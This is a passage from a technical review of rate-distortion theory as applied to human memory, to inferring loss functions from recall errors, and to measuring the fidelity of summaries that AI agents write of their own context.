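None of this shows that people give more memory to whatever matters more. The four-target study by Yoo and colleagues tests that idea fairly directly. Fourteen participants saw four dots and later moved their eyes to where one of them had been. The dots had a 60%, 30%, 10% and 0% chance of being tested, and the first three received an estimated 49%, 28% and 23% of memory. The dot with a 10% chance therefore got more than twice its proportional share, which makes sense for someone who wants to avoid very large errors.

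A second experiment put this strategy in conflict with a reward. After each eye movement, eleven participants drew a circle around the spot they had chosen. They won points if the circle contained the true location, and smaller circles won more. Ignoring the 10% dot altogether would have maximized their points. The participants nevertheless gave it about a quarter of their memory, and a model that maximizes points fitted their behavior very poorly. They continued to minimize the error of their memories instead. Yoo and colleagues suggest that people may find accurate memory rewarding in itself, or that planning for the points took more effort than it was worth.

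The circles also showed that people have some idea of how accurate each memory is. Participants drew larger circles when their errors were larger, even among dots with the same chance of being tested, although the correlations were modest (about 0.2 to 0.3).

A feature can also become important because people have learned to use it for a task. In a second experiment, Bates and colleagues taught 101 people to sort the artificial plants into two subspecies. Leaf width determined the subspecies for half of them, and leaf angle for the other half. Later trials were a random mix of sorting trials and memory trials, in which people had to say whether a second plant was identical to the first. When they saw the first plant, they didn't know which kind of trial it was. On the memory trials, people were relatively more sensitive to changes in the feature they used for sorting, although either feature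 could change.

The fitted model put capacity at 4.16 bits for the group that sorted by angle and 4.06 bits for the group that sorted by width, so the two groups seem to have had the same amount of memory but used it differently. The inferred loss function for the first group weighted errors about angle about 1.25 times as heavily as errors about width, while the one for the second group weighted them nearly equally. The effect is small but statistically significant, and it appeared after less than an hour's practice with imaginary plants.

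Asking people for more precision may not be enough to get it. Zhang and Luck (2011) had people report colors from memory, and gave positive feedback for answers within 60 degrees of the true color in one condition and only within 15 degrees in another. Memories were no more precise in the strict condition. Van den Berg and Ma replied with a simulation in which the effort of being more precise in such a task almost exactly cancels the benefit. They also cite an experiment with stronger incentives that did find an effect.

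### A fixed capacity or a price for storage

That reply depends on a different view of why memory is limited. Sims and colleagues and Jakob and colleagues assume a fixed capacity. Van den Berg and Ma instead give storage a price, mainly the energy that neurons use to fire. In their model, each item gets the precision J that minimizes

p × (expected loss at precision J) + λJ

where p is the probability that the experimenter will test the item and λ is the price of precision. (J is a quantity called Fisher information, which is roughly one divided by the squared error.) The number of other items doesn't appear in the formula at all. On this account, people remember eight colors less well than two because each of the eight has only a one-in-eight chance of being tested, so it isn't worth as much effort.

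In six experiments in which every item was equally likely to be tested, the model fitted better than one that divides a fixed total of precision equally among the items. The average advantage was 14 points per person on a standard score that penalizes extra parameters. A separate estimate, which let precision take any value for each number of items, was also evidence against a fixed total. Total precision rose and then fell as the number of items grew, peaking at about 3.5 items on average.

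A fixed number of bits does not imply a fixed total precision, though. Van den Berg and Ma describe the capacity limit of Sims and colleagues as similar to other fixed-resource models, but under the Gaussian formula the total depends on how the bits are divided. Four bits used on one item reduce its squared error by a factor of 256. Two bits on each of two items reduce each error by a factor of only 16, so the total precision is an eighth of what it was. A memory with a fixed number of bits should therefore lose total precision as items are added, so the 14-point advantage doesn't directly count against it. The rise between one item and three is harder to reconcile with a fixed number of bits, but it may partly reflect the limits of eyesight, which can matter more than memory when there is only one item to remember.

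In three more experiments, with 47 people, some items were more likely to be tested than others. A model that divides memory in proportion to those probabilities did clearly worse than van den Berg and Ma's model, whose total can change. But a model that divides a fixed total to minimize expected loss did about as well as theirs. It fitted 20 people better, and theirs fitted the other 27 better. The evidence that people divide their memory sensibly is therefore much stronger than the evidence about whether the total can change.

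The two accounts differ most clearly in their predictions about stakes, because making every item more important should improve memory only if there is a penalty on storage. The experiment mentioned earlier that found no effect of monetary reward favors a fixed capacity, unless the sums were too small to add much to people's existing motivation. A compactor with a fixed token budget is like a memory with a fixed capacity, and one that may write as long a summary as seems worthwhile is like a memory with a penalty on storage.

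A penalty on storage can also make it best to leave an item out completely. Van den Berg and Ma estimate that this is typically the case when the item has less than about a 9% chance of being tested. Eight of the 47 people saw items whose chance of being tested was below their personal threshold, and their answers about those items looked like pure guesses. But the model predicts that people will store either all items or none when all are equally likely to be tested, so it can't explain why people who had to report all six items in a display seemed to have stored only about half of them.

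The fits also leave the loss function uncertain. Van den Berg and Ma modeled the loss as the size of the error raised to a power, which they estimated from the data. This worked better than absolute error, squared error, the cosine that Jakob and colleagues later used, or a more flexible function that Sims had estimated from memory errors in 2015. But the average power was about 1.9 in one experiment and 0.01 in another, although people had to remember colors in both. A power of 1.9 is close to squared error, while at 0.01 a tiny mistake is nearly as bad as a huge one. People's priorities seem unlikely to differ so much between such similar tasks, so the estimates probably reflect other differences between the experiments.

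### How costs and tasks reshape a code

In these experiments the possible answers were colors, angles or lengths, and the loss depended on how far off the answer was. Marzen and DeDeo instead considered a world of separate states, with a randomly drawn loss for each way of confusing one state with another. They found that how much an organism must store as the number of states grows depends on the smallest possible loss from a mistake.

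If an organism can tolerate an average distortion above that of its least harmful mistake, the rate it needs eventually stops growing as the number of states increases. This is because new states bring new harmless synonyms, meaning states that the organism can confuse with one another with little harm. For instance, if one state in a hundred is always an acceptable stand-in for the true one, about 6.6 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 100) are enough for a thousand states or a billion, even if some other confusions are disastrous. Marzen and DeDeo compare this to a search engine, where people don't need longer queries as the web grows. But if the organism must keep its average distortion below that of its least harmful mistake, there are no harmless synonyms, and the required rate grows without limit, as the logarithm of the number of states.

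By the same reasoning, an agent whose work could unfold in many more ways wouldn't necessarily need longer summaries if most of the new possibilities were interchangeable for its purposes. How far this applies to agents is unclear, because Marzen and DeDeo drew their costs mostly at random, and real costs have more structure. For a continuous quantity under squared error, for example, a wider range always takes more bits.

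In *The geometry of efficient codes*, D'Amato, Lancia and Pezzulo (2025) trained neural networks to compress small images through a bottleneck of limited capacity and then reconstruct them. Each image showed two vertical bars, one above the other, each in one of 13 positions, for 169 possible combinations. With a capacity of about 14 bits, the networks' internal code arranged the images in a square, with one side for each bar's position. With less than half a bit, the images collapsed into four clusters, one for each combination of left and right, and the networks reproduced only four typical pictures. Adding a task can also reshape a code.

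D'Amato and colleagues then gave some networks a second task, such as judging whether the upper bar was to the left of the lower one. At every capacity they tried, these networks reconstructed the images less accurately than networks that only did reconstruction. The network with four such tasks was the least accurate.

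## Inferring a loss function from memory errors

Researchers know the loss function of a neural network they trained, but they have to infer the loss function of a person, or of a model somebody else trained, from behavior. Ordinary decision theory works out the best action from beliefs and losses. In inverse decision theory, researchers assume that the observed action was the best one and solve for the losses that would make it so. For memory, they assume that the person or model makes the best possible use of a limited capacity, count the errors, and take as the loss function the distortion measure under which those errors would be optimal.

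### Choices, recall and identification

The most direct way to learn what people want to avoid is to let them choose. Körding, Fukunaga and colleagues (2004), in *A Neuroeconomics Approach to Inferring Utility Functions in Sensorimotor Control*, did this with physical effort. Five people held the handle of a robot arm, which pushed against their hand with two pulses of different strength and duration. They picked the one that had taken less effort, and felt it again. Forty such choices were enough to find a pair of pulses that a person found equally bad. The results didn't fit any simple rule, such as minimizing the peak force, the force times the duration, or the squared force times the duration. People even preferred a two-second pulse to a one-second pulse, probably because the longer pulses built up more slowly and gave their arm time to adjust.

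Choices like these show only which losses are larger, so people would choose the same pulses if every loss were squared. To put numbers on the losses, Körding and colleagues assumed that feeling a pulse twice is exactly twice as bad as feeling it once, and they looked for a small pulse that was as bad felt twice in a row as a larger pulse felt once.

People don't choose their memory errors, so the loss function has to be inferred from how often each error occurs. Sims (2015), in *The cost of misremembering*, applied inverse decision theory to a standard recall experiment, in which people see something, wait, and report it from memory. Many earlier models treated a memory as the original plus random noise. Sims instead used the pattern of errors to infer which errors matter, and found that this described several data sets better than the alternatives. Van den Berg and Ma credit the approach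 with a simple explanation of why memory errors don't follow a bell curve.

Sims also compared the results with a memory that would be optimal for the everyday task of correcting the eyes' aim after a rapid movement misses its target. This comparison is useful because its loss function is not inferred from the memory data.

*Rate-distortion theory and human perception* (Sims, 2016) shows how much depends on the choice of candidate loss functions. In one example, absolute identification, people learn a name for each of several similar stimuli, then name one shown alone. The obvious loss function is 0 for the right name and 1 for any wrong one, since that matches the feedback people received. By this standard they were inefficient, because a channel with the same number of bits could have made fewer mistakes. The optimal channel for this loss function spreads its errors evenly over all the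 wrong names (if the stimuli are equally common). People mostly confuse neighboring stimuli, so they use some of their capacity to avoid big mistakes that this loss function penalizes no more than small ones.

Sims then tried a more flexible loss function, with an adjustable reference value for each stimulus, and it fitted almost perfectly. The error counts are therefore consistent with people being either inefficient at the task they were given or efficient at a slightly different task, in which a near miss is better than a wild guess.

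### What the errors determine

To see what error counts can establish, we can solve the optimal-channel formula for the distortion. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

d(x, x̂) = −(1/β) ln[ Q(x̂|x) / Q̄(x̂) ] + a term that depends only on x

The ratio compares how often the memory returns x̂ when the original was x with how often it returns x̂ overall. If x̂ turns up more often than usual after x, it must be correct or a mistake with low loss, and if it turns up much less often than usual, it must be a mistake with high loss.

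Suppose we don't know the loss function of the backup memory in the earlier example. The memory misses a real backup 58% of the time and reports a nonexistent one about once in 80,000 times, so it reports a finished backup in 21% of all sessions. When the backup is real, the logarithm is ln(0.42/0.21) = 0.69 for the correct answer and ln(0.58/0.79) = −0.31 for the wrong one. The loss is therefore 1.0/β higher for missing a real backup than for remembering it. The same calculation for reporting a failed backup as finished gives 10/β, so we can recover the 10 to 1 ratio between the two mistakes from the errors alone.

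We can't infer the loss function's overall scale from memory errors, or any added term that depends only on the situation x, since neither affects the optimal channel at a fixed budget. We can infer how much worse each error is than the correct answer in the same situation, up to that unknown scale. By convention, researchers usually set the loss of a correct answer to zero.

This is still more than choices alone can provide, because we can infer a ratio from these errors but only an order from the choices of Körding's subjects. The extra information comes from assuming that the memory is optimal, so that an error's frequency depends exponentially on its loss.

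The method works least well for the most serious errors. In 1,000 sessions with a failed backup, an observer would almost certainly see no false reports. That would show that false reports happen less than about 0.3% of the time, and so are at least 4.5 times as bad as missed backups, but ratios of 10, 100 or infinity would fit equally well.

### Every channel is optimal for something

This calculation does not check whether the memory was optimal, and a result from engineering shows how serious that is. In *To Code, or Not to Code*, Gastpar, Rimoldi and Vetterli (2003) asked when a signal can be sent over a noisy line without first being encoded. They fixed the code and solved for the loss function, the reverse of the usual approach, using a formula that they trace to a 1981 textbook by Csiszár and Körner. They concluded that any code is optimal for a suitable loss function. For memory,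 this means that every channel is the best possible at its own rate under some distortion measure.

The proof is short. Given any channel Q, define

d(x, x̂) = −log₂[ Q(x̂|x) / Q̄(x̂) ]

The average of this distortion is the negative of the channel's mutual information, so D = −R. Because the Kullback-Leibler divergence is never negative, any other channel has a rate of at least −D, where D is now that channel's average distortion under the same measure. A channel with the same average distortion or less therefore needs at least as many bits. Some of these distortions are negative, but adding a large enough term that depends only on x makes them all positive without affecting the argument.

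A memory that is usually wrong can still be optimal for some loss function. One that gets yes-or-no questions wrong 79% of the time carries about a quarter of a bit per question, the same as one that gets them right 79% of the time. It is the optimal memory at that rate for a loss function that penalizes correct answers.

Every memory therefore optimizes some loss function, so saying that a particular memory does so tells us nothing about it. The claim becomes informative if researchers restrict the candidate loss functions before they look at the errors, or if they use the inferred function to predict errors in new conditions. Prediction is a good test because, once the loss function has been inferred at one rate, only β is free at another, and adjusting that one number has to reproduce the whole table of errors at the new rate. This is why the consonant experiment, in which Sims predicted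 how the slopes would change as the noise increased, is persuasive. Researchers can also change how often each original occurs, which should shift the errors by a calculable amount while the loss function stays the same.

### A loss function for color

Sims, Ma and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring the Cost Function in Color Perception and Memory*, limited the loss function in advance. They reanalyzed experiments by Bae and colleagues in which people matched a patch of color to a point on a wheel of 180 hues. In one version the patch stayed on the screen, and in the other it disappeared before people answered. Even with the patch in view, answers bunched around certain hues. The proposed loss function was

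½[1 − cos(x̂ − x)] + the probability that x and x̂ belong to different color categories

The first part of the loss grows with distance around the color wheel. The second is an extra penalty for crossing a boundary between color categories, such as yellow and green. Sims and colleagues motivate this penalty with the example of fruit. Confusing two shades of ripe yellow makes little difference, but mistaking green for yellow can mean eating an unripe banana.

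The positions and widths of the categories came from a separate task, in which people pointed to the best example of pink, orange, yellow, green, blue and purple. That left seven numbers to fit to the matching errors, the strength of each of the six categories and the capacity. Both parts of the loss function were necessary. On a standard score where a difference of 10 is strong evidence, dropping the category cost worsened the model's score by 295 points when the patch was in view and by 1,160 points when people matched it from memory. Dropping the distance cost worsened it by several thousand points.

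The comparison between the two versions is the best evidence in the study. Sims and colleagues fitted the category strengths separately in each, and the loss functions were nearly the same, except that the purple category had no influence in the memory version. Almost all the drop in accuracy came from capacity, which fell from 3.02 bits to 2.60, or from about eight distinguishable colors to six. One would expect this pattern if a person's loss function stayed the same while their capacity varied with the circumstances.

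The exact shape of the loss function is less certain. Replacing the cosine with a more flexible curve improved the score by 247 and 152 points. The flexible curve predicts more very small errors and more very large ones, which matches the earlier recall results. Sims and colleagues also pooled all participants' answers, so the fitted function might not describe any individual participant.

Bae and colleagues had already explained the same data without a loss function. In their model, the brain stores a color category and an exact hue separately, then combines them. Sims and colleagues don't try to replace this account of how categories affect memory, since their own model is about why they do. The good fit of the Sims model therefore doesn't show that the brain contains anything like a table of losses.

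### Beliefs that look like losses

Prior expectations can bias an answer just as a loss function can. Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar, in *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception*, consider an observer who makes a noisy measurement and then gives the answer with the lowest expected loss. The expected loss depends only on the product of three functions: how likely each true value was beforehand (the prior), how likely the measurement is for each true value (the likelihood), and the loss. If we multiply the prior by some function of the true value and divide the loss by the same function, the product doesn't change, so the observer gives the same answers.

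Suppose that an agent isn't sure whether a backup finished. It might expect failure and success to be equally likely, and treat reporting a failed backup as finished as ten times as bad as reporting a finished backup as failed. Or it might expect failure to be ten times as likely as success and treat the two mistakes as equally bad. It would make the same decisions in both cases.

Rate-distortion theory removes some of this freedom, because the noise follows from the loss function and the capacity instead of being assumed separately. The prior is still a problem, because researchers calculate Q̄ from the frequencies in their experiment, and people may expect different ones. The discrepancy then raises or lowers the inferred loss for each answer. Someone who overestimates how common blue is will look like someone who doesn't mind answering "blue" by mistake. This affects the color study too,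 because people may have brought expectations from everyday life even though the experimenters showed all hues equally often. A rival model from 2014 explains category effects in color memory through prior knowledge.

Acerbi and colleagues list several remedies. Researchers can restrict the noise on theoretical grounds, assume that people adopt the loss function built into the experiment's rewards, or measure the parts separately in other conditions. Relying on the rewards is risky because, in the four-target experiment by Yoo and colleagues, people kept minimizing their errors even when the points favored a different strategy.

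The severity of the problem also varies between experiments, and researchers can check it by simulation before recruiting participants. When Acerbi and colleagues simulated a task that involved judging short time intervals, their estimates of sensory noise and hand-movement noise traded off against each other and differed from the true values. In a task that involved judging speed, the components they recovered were fairly robust.

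### Cost matrices for people and vision networks

In *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry*, the largest study of this kind so far, Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026) inferred loss functions for people and 18 vision networks on the same task. The task was to sort altered photographs into 16 categories, such as dog, truck and clock. There were 12 types of alteration, including blur, added noise and reduced contrast, most of them at several strengths. The human data came from about 168,000 trials in two existing collections. The networks date from 2014 to 2022, which is old by current standards. They include ResNet-152, a standard image classifier, and CLIP, which learned from captioned images.

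For each table of confusions, Caglar and colleagues searched for the 16-by-16 loss matrix whose optimal channel best matched it. The predicted probabilities typically differed from the observed ones by only 0.01 to 0.03. The researchers present this close fit as validation of the approach, but it is weak evidence for the same reason that Sims's exponential curves are. The loss matrix has 240 free numbers, as many as the table it has to fit. The procedure even produced rate-distortion curves for ten untrained networks with random connections, whose 6.2% accuracy was no better than guessing.

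Prior assumptions keep the method from fitting every table exactly. It assumes that mistakes have a high loss, that correct answers have almost none, and that confusing a dog with a cat has about the same loss as confusing a cat with a dog. These assumptions also set the overall scale of the losses, which the errors alone don't determine.

Caglar and colleagues traced a rate-distortion curve from each matrix and measured how much the curve's slope varies. They interpret a large variation as a sign that performance holds up for a while as conditions get worse and then collapses. CLIP's accuracy did not differ significantly from people's, but its variation was 1.9 times the human value. For BagNet-9, a much less accurate network that uses only small patches of each image, it was 79 times the human value. These multiples depend heavily on the range of β used to trace the curve, but the ranking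 of the systems changes much less.

Researchers can compare the inferred costs with complete records of internal activity in networks, but not in people. If the costs reflect something inside the network, then categories that are costly to confuse should produce dissimilar activity. In the 15 networks that Caglar and colleagues checked, the correlation between cost and dissimilarity was positive but tiny, with a median of 0.08 in the next-to-last layer. A coarser measure, the total area under the rate-distortion curve, had a correlation of 0.41 with the average dissimilarity between categories after they controlled for accuracy. The method seems to measure how well a network separates its categories overall much better than it measures the cost of any particular mistake.

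A companion paper, *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026), supports this reading. The researchers ran 1,800 simulations in which they set the losses themselves. The calculation failed in 138 of them. In another 509, the correlation between the recovered and true losses was at most 0.2, even when differences in direction were ignored. Recovery was hardest when a few strong, one-way mistakes dominated. The researchers therefore claim to recover only the summary measures of the curve, not the loss matrix itself.

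Some findings in the companion paper don't depend on inferred costs. In the raw counts, people mistook one category for the other more often than the reverse in 71% of category pairs, and networks did so in 54%. But where networks showed this asymmetry, it was on average more than three times as large as in people.

The vision networks also show that an inferred loss function can differ from the one used in training. Standard training for a classifier like ResNet-152 penalizes a low probability for the right category and treats all the wrong categories alike, but the inferred losses vary between mistakes. Dogs look more like cats than like trucks in photographs, so a network confuses dogs with cats more often, and the inferred matrix gives that mistake a low loss.

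### What a test on summaries would need

All these experiments on memory and perception used a fixed set of stimuli and a known list of answers. A summary is free text, so an experimenter would first have to create such a list. The experimenter could plant facts with a few possible values in an agent's history, such as which of four files contains a bug or whether the user has forbidden deletions. The agent would compact the history and then answer questions about each fact. "I don't know" would have to count as a separate reconstruction, because an agent that knows it has forgotten something can look it up or ask.

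For yes-or-no facts with equally likely answers, the arithmetic is easy. Rearranging the error-rate formula from the four-facts example gives

βw = ln[(1 − e)/e]

where e is the error rate and w is the weight of the fact. In that example, the agent misremembered the location of the failing test 3% of the time and the library version 24% of the time. The formula gives about 3.5 and 1.15, a ratio of three to one, which is correct because the weights were 9 and 3.

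But a weight is the probability of use multiplied by the loss from an error, and memory errors don't separate the two. If a compactor often drops the user's rule about deletions, it may assign a low loss to breaking the rule or a low probability to the agent ever having reason to delete anything. To tell these apart, the experimenter would have to change how often possible deletions come up, make that change apparent to the compactor, and keep the loss from breaking the rule the same.

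A harder problem is that the formula assumes the memory is on the rate-distortion curve, and a compactor that handles one history at a time usually can't reach that curve. An error rate of 3% could mean that the summary omitted the fact in 6% of runs and the agent then guessed correctly half the time. Those omissions may depend more on randomness in the model's word choice than on the importance of the fact. The agent may also misread a summary that contains the fact. To check for misreading, the experimenter could have the agent answer the same questions from a complete summary written by hand.

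The inferred weights would be more credible if they also predicted error rates at budgets not used to estimate them. An experimenter could plant 20 facts, estimate their weights with a budget of 2,000 tokens, and then predict the error rates at 1,000 and 4,000 tokens. At each new budget, a single value of β would have to account for all 20 error rates. This would take many runs, since even a rough estimate of a one-in-a-thousand error rate requires several thousand compactions.

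One could also follow Körding and colleagues and offer the compactor a choice between two summaries of equal length, each missing a different fact. This does not assume that the memory is optimal. However, the choices would only rank the omissions, not show how much worse one is than another, and the facts a model picks when asked may not be the ones it keeps when it writes a summary itself.

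## Fidelity to the record

The four-facts example needed a loss value for forgetting each fact, and a compactor seldom has such values. The obvious substitute is to count as a loss whatever part of the history a reader can't rebuild correctly from the summary. Measures that do this are called measures of fidelity to the record. They can compare the exact wording or the meaning, count the bits that survive, or check only whether the rebuilt version looks like a real history. Different measures often rank the same two summaries in opposite orders.

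### Exact wording and similar meaning

The simplest measures count the words and short phrases that a summary shares with the original. ROUGE and BLEU, the standard scores for automatic summaries and translations, work this way. Agents often need exact wording, because a file won't open if one letter of its path is wrong. The compaction prompt in *Beyond Token Savings* (2026), a study of context compression for agents, therefore calls for exact file paths, line numbers and error messages, and for verbatim quotation of commands and test results where possible.

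Word overlap is a poor measure of whether a summary preserves an instruction. Suppose the user wrote "Never delete files without asking me". The summary "Always delete files without asking me" keeps five of the six words but reverses the meaning, while "Get the user's permission before removing anything" keeps none of the words but preserves the instruction. *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (2025) describes both problems with word-based scores, which miss paraphrases and barely penalize a changed meaning when the words stay the same.

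Measures of meaning use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to pieces of text so that related pieces get similar numbers. These measures can compare whole sentences or individual tokens. BERTScore, a widely used measure, matches each token of one text with the most similar token of the other and averages the similarities. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) describes it as more robust to paraphrase than word counts.

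Embeddings reflect the topic of a text more closely than what the text says about it. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) points out that the usual notion of similarity is mainly about topic and ignores negation, so an embedding may not separate "never" from "always". Embeddings also handle numbers poorly. When Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025) changed the figures in earnings calls, company filings, news articles and social media posts for *FinNuE*, BERTScore often gave high similarity scores to pairs with very different financial meanings.

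Suppose the user says "Fetch at most 100 records per request". One summary says "Fetch a reasonable number of records per request" and another says "Limit: 100". The first would probably score higher, since it is a full sentence on the same topic. It would be enough for a manager who wants a rough idea of what the agent is doing. But an agent about to write the next request needs the number, and without it might choose 5,000.

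*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) gives a similar example from pharmacology. "Erlotinib is effective against several EGFR family kinases" accurately summarizes a table of measurements but is useless to anyone who needs the drug's potency against a particular target. The paper holds that compression discards specific values first. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a more recent study of agents that analyze data, found less severe loss. After each rewrite of their working memory, most models kept 92 to 100% of the values they had computed. Those values were the results the agents were working toward, though, so a model could recognize their importance more easily than that of a limit the user mentioned once in passing.

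### What counts as a small error

Any measure of meaning needs to specify which differences are small. Nagy, Török and Orbán (2020), in *Optimal forgetting*, propose that in human memory the brain's own model of the world supplies the distortion measure. This is a generative model, which describes how hidden causes, such as the topic of a conversation or the type of an object, give rise to the details that people observe. In "semantic compression", memory stores the hidden causes and makes up likely details at recall. An error is small if it leaves the hidden causes as they were, however many words or pixels it changes.

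Lossy compression explains a well-known kind of false memory. In the Deese–Roediger–McDermott experiment, people study a list of words that are all associated with a word not on the list, called the lure. They later recall the lure about as often as the words they studied. Nagy and colleagues trained a neural network to compress 40-word Wikipedia excerpts into 100 numbers and regenerate the words. Given the lists from the experiment, the network also produced the lures about as often as the studied words. It had in effect stored each list's topic, which the lure fits as well as the studied words do.

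They then trained networks to compress more heavily, as a stand-in for the passage of time. Recall of studied words fell steadily. Recall of lures rose at first, and fell only when the networks had too little capacity left to retain even the topic. People show a similar pattern. In one experiment, their recall of studied words had dropped sharply after three weeks while their recall of lures had hardly changed. In another, they recalled almost no lures after two months. The match is only in general shape, because the theory doesn't specify how much compression corresponds to a week, and the researchers had to train a separate network for each level of compression.

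The same approach makes error size depend on experience. Networks trained on more chess games got much better at rebuilding positions from real games, but improved far less on boards with the pieces shuffled. Chess masters are also much better than beginners at rebuilding real positions, but lose most of that advantage on shuffled boards.

Bates and Jacobs (2020), in *Efficient Data Compression in Perception and Perceptual Memory*, show that memory can become biased toward the typical in two ways. In one simulation, the stimuli came in two clusters and the loss was squared error. At high capacity the memory returned roughly the original stimulus, but at low capacity it returned the center of the nearest cluster. In the other simulation, the stimuli were evenly spread, but the loss was high for confusing members of different categories, such as mistaking a poisonous plant for an edible one.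 Memory was again biased toward categories, and the bias grew as capacity fell. It would be hard to tell the two cases apart from the errors alone, which is the difficulty with priors and losses described in the previous section.

Unusual details take the most bits to store, and a language model with a detailed model of its domain can replace them with more likely ones when it writes a summary. Suppose a server listens on port 8081, while nearly all similar servers use 8080. If the summary gives 8080, or just "the usual port", the error is tiny by the semantic measure, but the agent's next attempt to connect will fail.

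### Mutual information as a score

The mutual information I(X;Z) between the history X and the summary Z can measure fidelity in bits, without a definition of similarity. This quantity is the rate, which one normally tries to keep low, but as a measure of fidelity it should be as high as the token budget allows.

This too amounts to a choice of loss function. Suppose a reader of the summary assigns a probability to every possible history, and the loss is −log₂ of the probability given to the true one. For the best possible reader, the average loss is

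H(X|Z) = H(X) − I(X;Z)

The entropy H(X) doesn't depend on the summary, so maximizing mutual information is the same as minimizing this loss.

Every bit then counts equally, whatever it is about. A random identifier of eight hexadecimal digits carries 32 bits, while the answer to whether the user has forbidden deletions carries at most one. If two summaries differ only in which of these they include, the one with the identifier scores higher, even though the other better helps the agent follow its instructions. The score also doesn't depend on truth as such, because reversing every yes-or-no answer loses no bits, as in the earlier example of a memory that was usually wrong.

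He, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, used mutual information to score compressors. In their setup, one language model condenses a long document and a second model, the predictor, answers a question from the condensed version. To estimate the information, they took N documents and had the compressor write several summaries of each. For every summary z they computed how probable it was given its own document, compared with how probable it was on average across all N documents:

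estimate = average of log [ p(z | own document) / mean of p(z | document) over all N ]

For N documents, a summary's score ranges from zero, if it would suit any of them, to log N, if it could only have come from its own document. The score is straightforward to calculate because language models assign a probability to every token. However, models with 1 to 3 billion parameters sometimes gave high probabilities to nonsense, so He and colleagues mostly used a larger model from a different family to compute them.

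The ceiling of log N is a serious limitation. With 20 documents, as in the tests on clinical records, it is about 4.3 bits, while a record of more than 5,000 words surely contains thousands. The estimate measures how well one can tell which document a summary came from, so a summary consisting only of the patient's date of birth could reach the ceiling without answering any medical questions. The larger Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-3 compressors reached it on these records, and beyond that point the score can't show whether one summary is better than another.

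The compressor's size made a large difference. Compared with the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5, the 7-billion version led to 1.6 times the accuracy, with summaries 4.6 times shorter and 5.5 times as much information per token. (Most of the last gain must come from the shorter summaries, since 5.5 divided by 4.6 is only 1.2.) On the clinical records, enlarging the compressor from about 1 to 7 billion parameters raised accuracy by 60%, while enlarging the predictor from 70 to 405 billion raised it by 12%; a predictor can't recover information the compressor left out. Asking the compressor for three, six or nine sentences had little effect on accuracy or on the estimated information.

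The link between the estimate and accuracy is less clear than the main figure suggests. He et al. report a correlation of −0.84 between the estimate and perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the correct answer a higher probability. This accounts for 71% of the variation in perplexity on a set of web pages. For accuracy, they fitted curves in which errors fall as information per token rises. Larger models may also write summaries that are both more informative and better in other ways, which would produce a correlation even if the information itself had little effect. In most of the tests, the compressor also knew the question in advance, which a compactor doesn't. The compressors were small models from 2024 and 2025, so the exact multiples probably don't hold for the models that now summarize their own work.

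### Plausibility and its price

The remaining measure doesn't compare a reconstruction with its own original at all. Plausibility, which engineers call realism or perceptual quality, depends on whether the reconstructions as a group look like the originals as a group. Blau and Michaeli (2019), in *Rethinking Lossy Compression*, added it to rate-distortion theory as a third quantity:

R(D,P) = min I(X;X̂), over all channels whose average distortion is at most D and for which the distributions of X and X̂ differ by at most P

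When P is zero, reconstructions have exactly the same statistics as originals. A decoder can achieve this by ignoring what was stored and returning a random sample from the source. Niu, Bai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rate–Distortion–Perception Trade-Off in Information Theory, Generative Models, and Intelligent Communications* that zero distortion implies perfect realism, but not the reverse. An invented but typical test log therefore looks more realistic than the note "three tests failed, names lost", but is much worse for anyone who has to fix the tests.

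The build times from earlier show why making memories more realistic makes them less accurate. Real build times had a variance of 16, and with one bit per build the lowest squared error was 4. The remembered times in that scheme have a variance of only 12, because imprecise memories stay closer to the average. To make them as varied as real build times, the decoder can add random variation with a variance of 4. The list then looks genuine, but the added variation is unrelated to the actual builds, so the squared error rises from 4 to 8.

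Blau and Michaeli proved that this is as bad as it needs to get under squared error. At any given rate, perfect realism at most doubles the lowest possible error:

R(D,0) ≤ R(D/2,∞)

They add that the increase in error is often smaller. For the build times, the error could be as low as 4.3 if the encoder and decoder shared a supply of random numbers. *Survey on Visual Signal Coding and Processing with Generative Models* (2024) cites a later result that the error exactly doubles, which applies when the encoder and decoder share no random numbers.

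The trade-off is most severe when few bits are available. Blau and Michaeli analyzed a yes-or-no source in which one answer comes up a tenth of the time. For example, suppose that 10 of 100 tests failed and the agent remembers nothing about which ones. If it reports that all 100 passed, it is wrong about 10. If it reports ten failures chosen at random, which looks far more like a real result, it is wrong about 18 on average.

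By analogy, a compactor that has to write fluent, specific prose from a thin record may be less accurate. The analogy is limited because nobody expects a summary to have the same statistics as the history, and squared error isn't defined for sentences. The pressure to invent would also come more from a demand for detail than from fluency, since "Some tests failed" is fluent and invents nothing. In *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Summarization*, Arda and Yener (2025) left the naturalness of summaries for future work.

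In *Semantic Transferability of Generative Rate–Distortion–Perception Systems*, Jeon, Hwang and Lim (2026) describe a division of labor in modern image compression that does carry over to agent memory. The decoder must preserve what is specific to the original and generate plausible detail for the rest. Unlike someone looking at a compressed photograph of a lawn, an agent reading a summary needs to know which details are real, but well-written invented details look the same as real ones.

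Many of the errors that He and colleagues classified are of this kind. In 36% of the compressors' errors, the summary contained a wrong answer. In 33% it contained no answer, and in 30% it lacked some of the necessary detail. For a question about when a patient was first diagnosed with heart disease, the summary gave October 1995 and cited a biopsy. The biopsy was of a transplanted kidney, and the correct answer was 1989.

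A false memory can be an efficient use of space. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, consider a memory that must distinguish a few true facts from a vast number of plausible false ones. They prove that under a logarithmic loss, the best memory of limited size assigns high confidence to all the true facts and the same confidence to some false ones. Forgetting some facts, or assigning slightly lower confidence to everything, would give a higher loss. Their theorem concerns facts stored in a model's weights, where every possible claim must get some level of confidence. It applies only loosely to written summaries, because a summary can omit a fact and an agent can treat whatever is missing as unknown.

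### The case for fidelity

Many agent researchers think fidelity is the wrong aim. *FOCUS* (2026) states that compression for agents "is not required to faithfully reconstruct every past event", only to preserve what matters for later decisions. Similarity to the record has also proved a rather poor predictor of usefulness. But selecting what matters for later decisions requires predicting them, and *FOCUS* lists the inability to observe an agent's future as a central difficulty.

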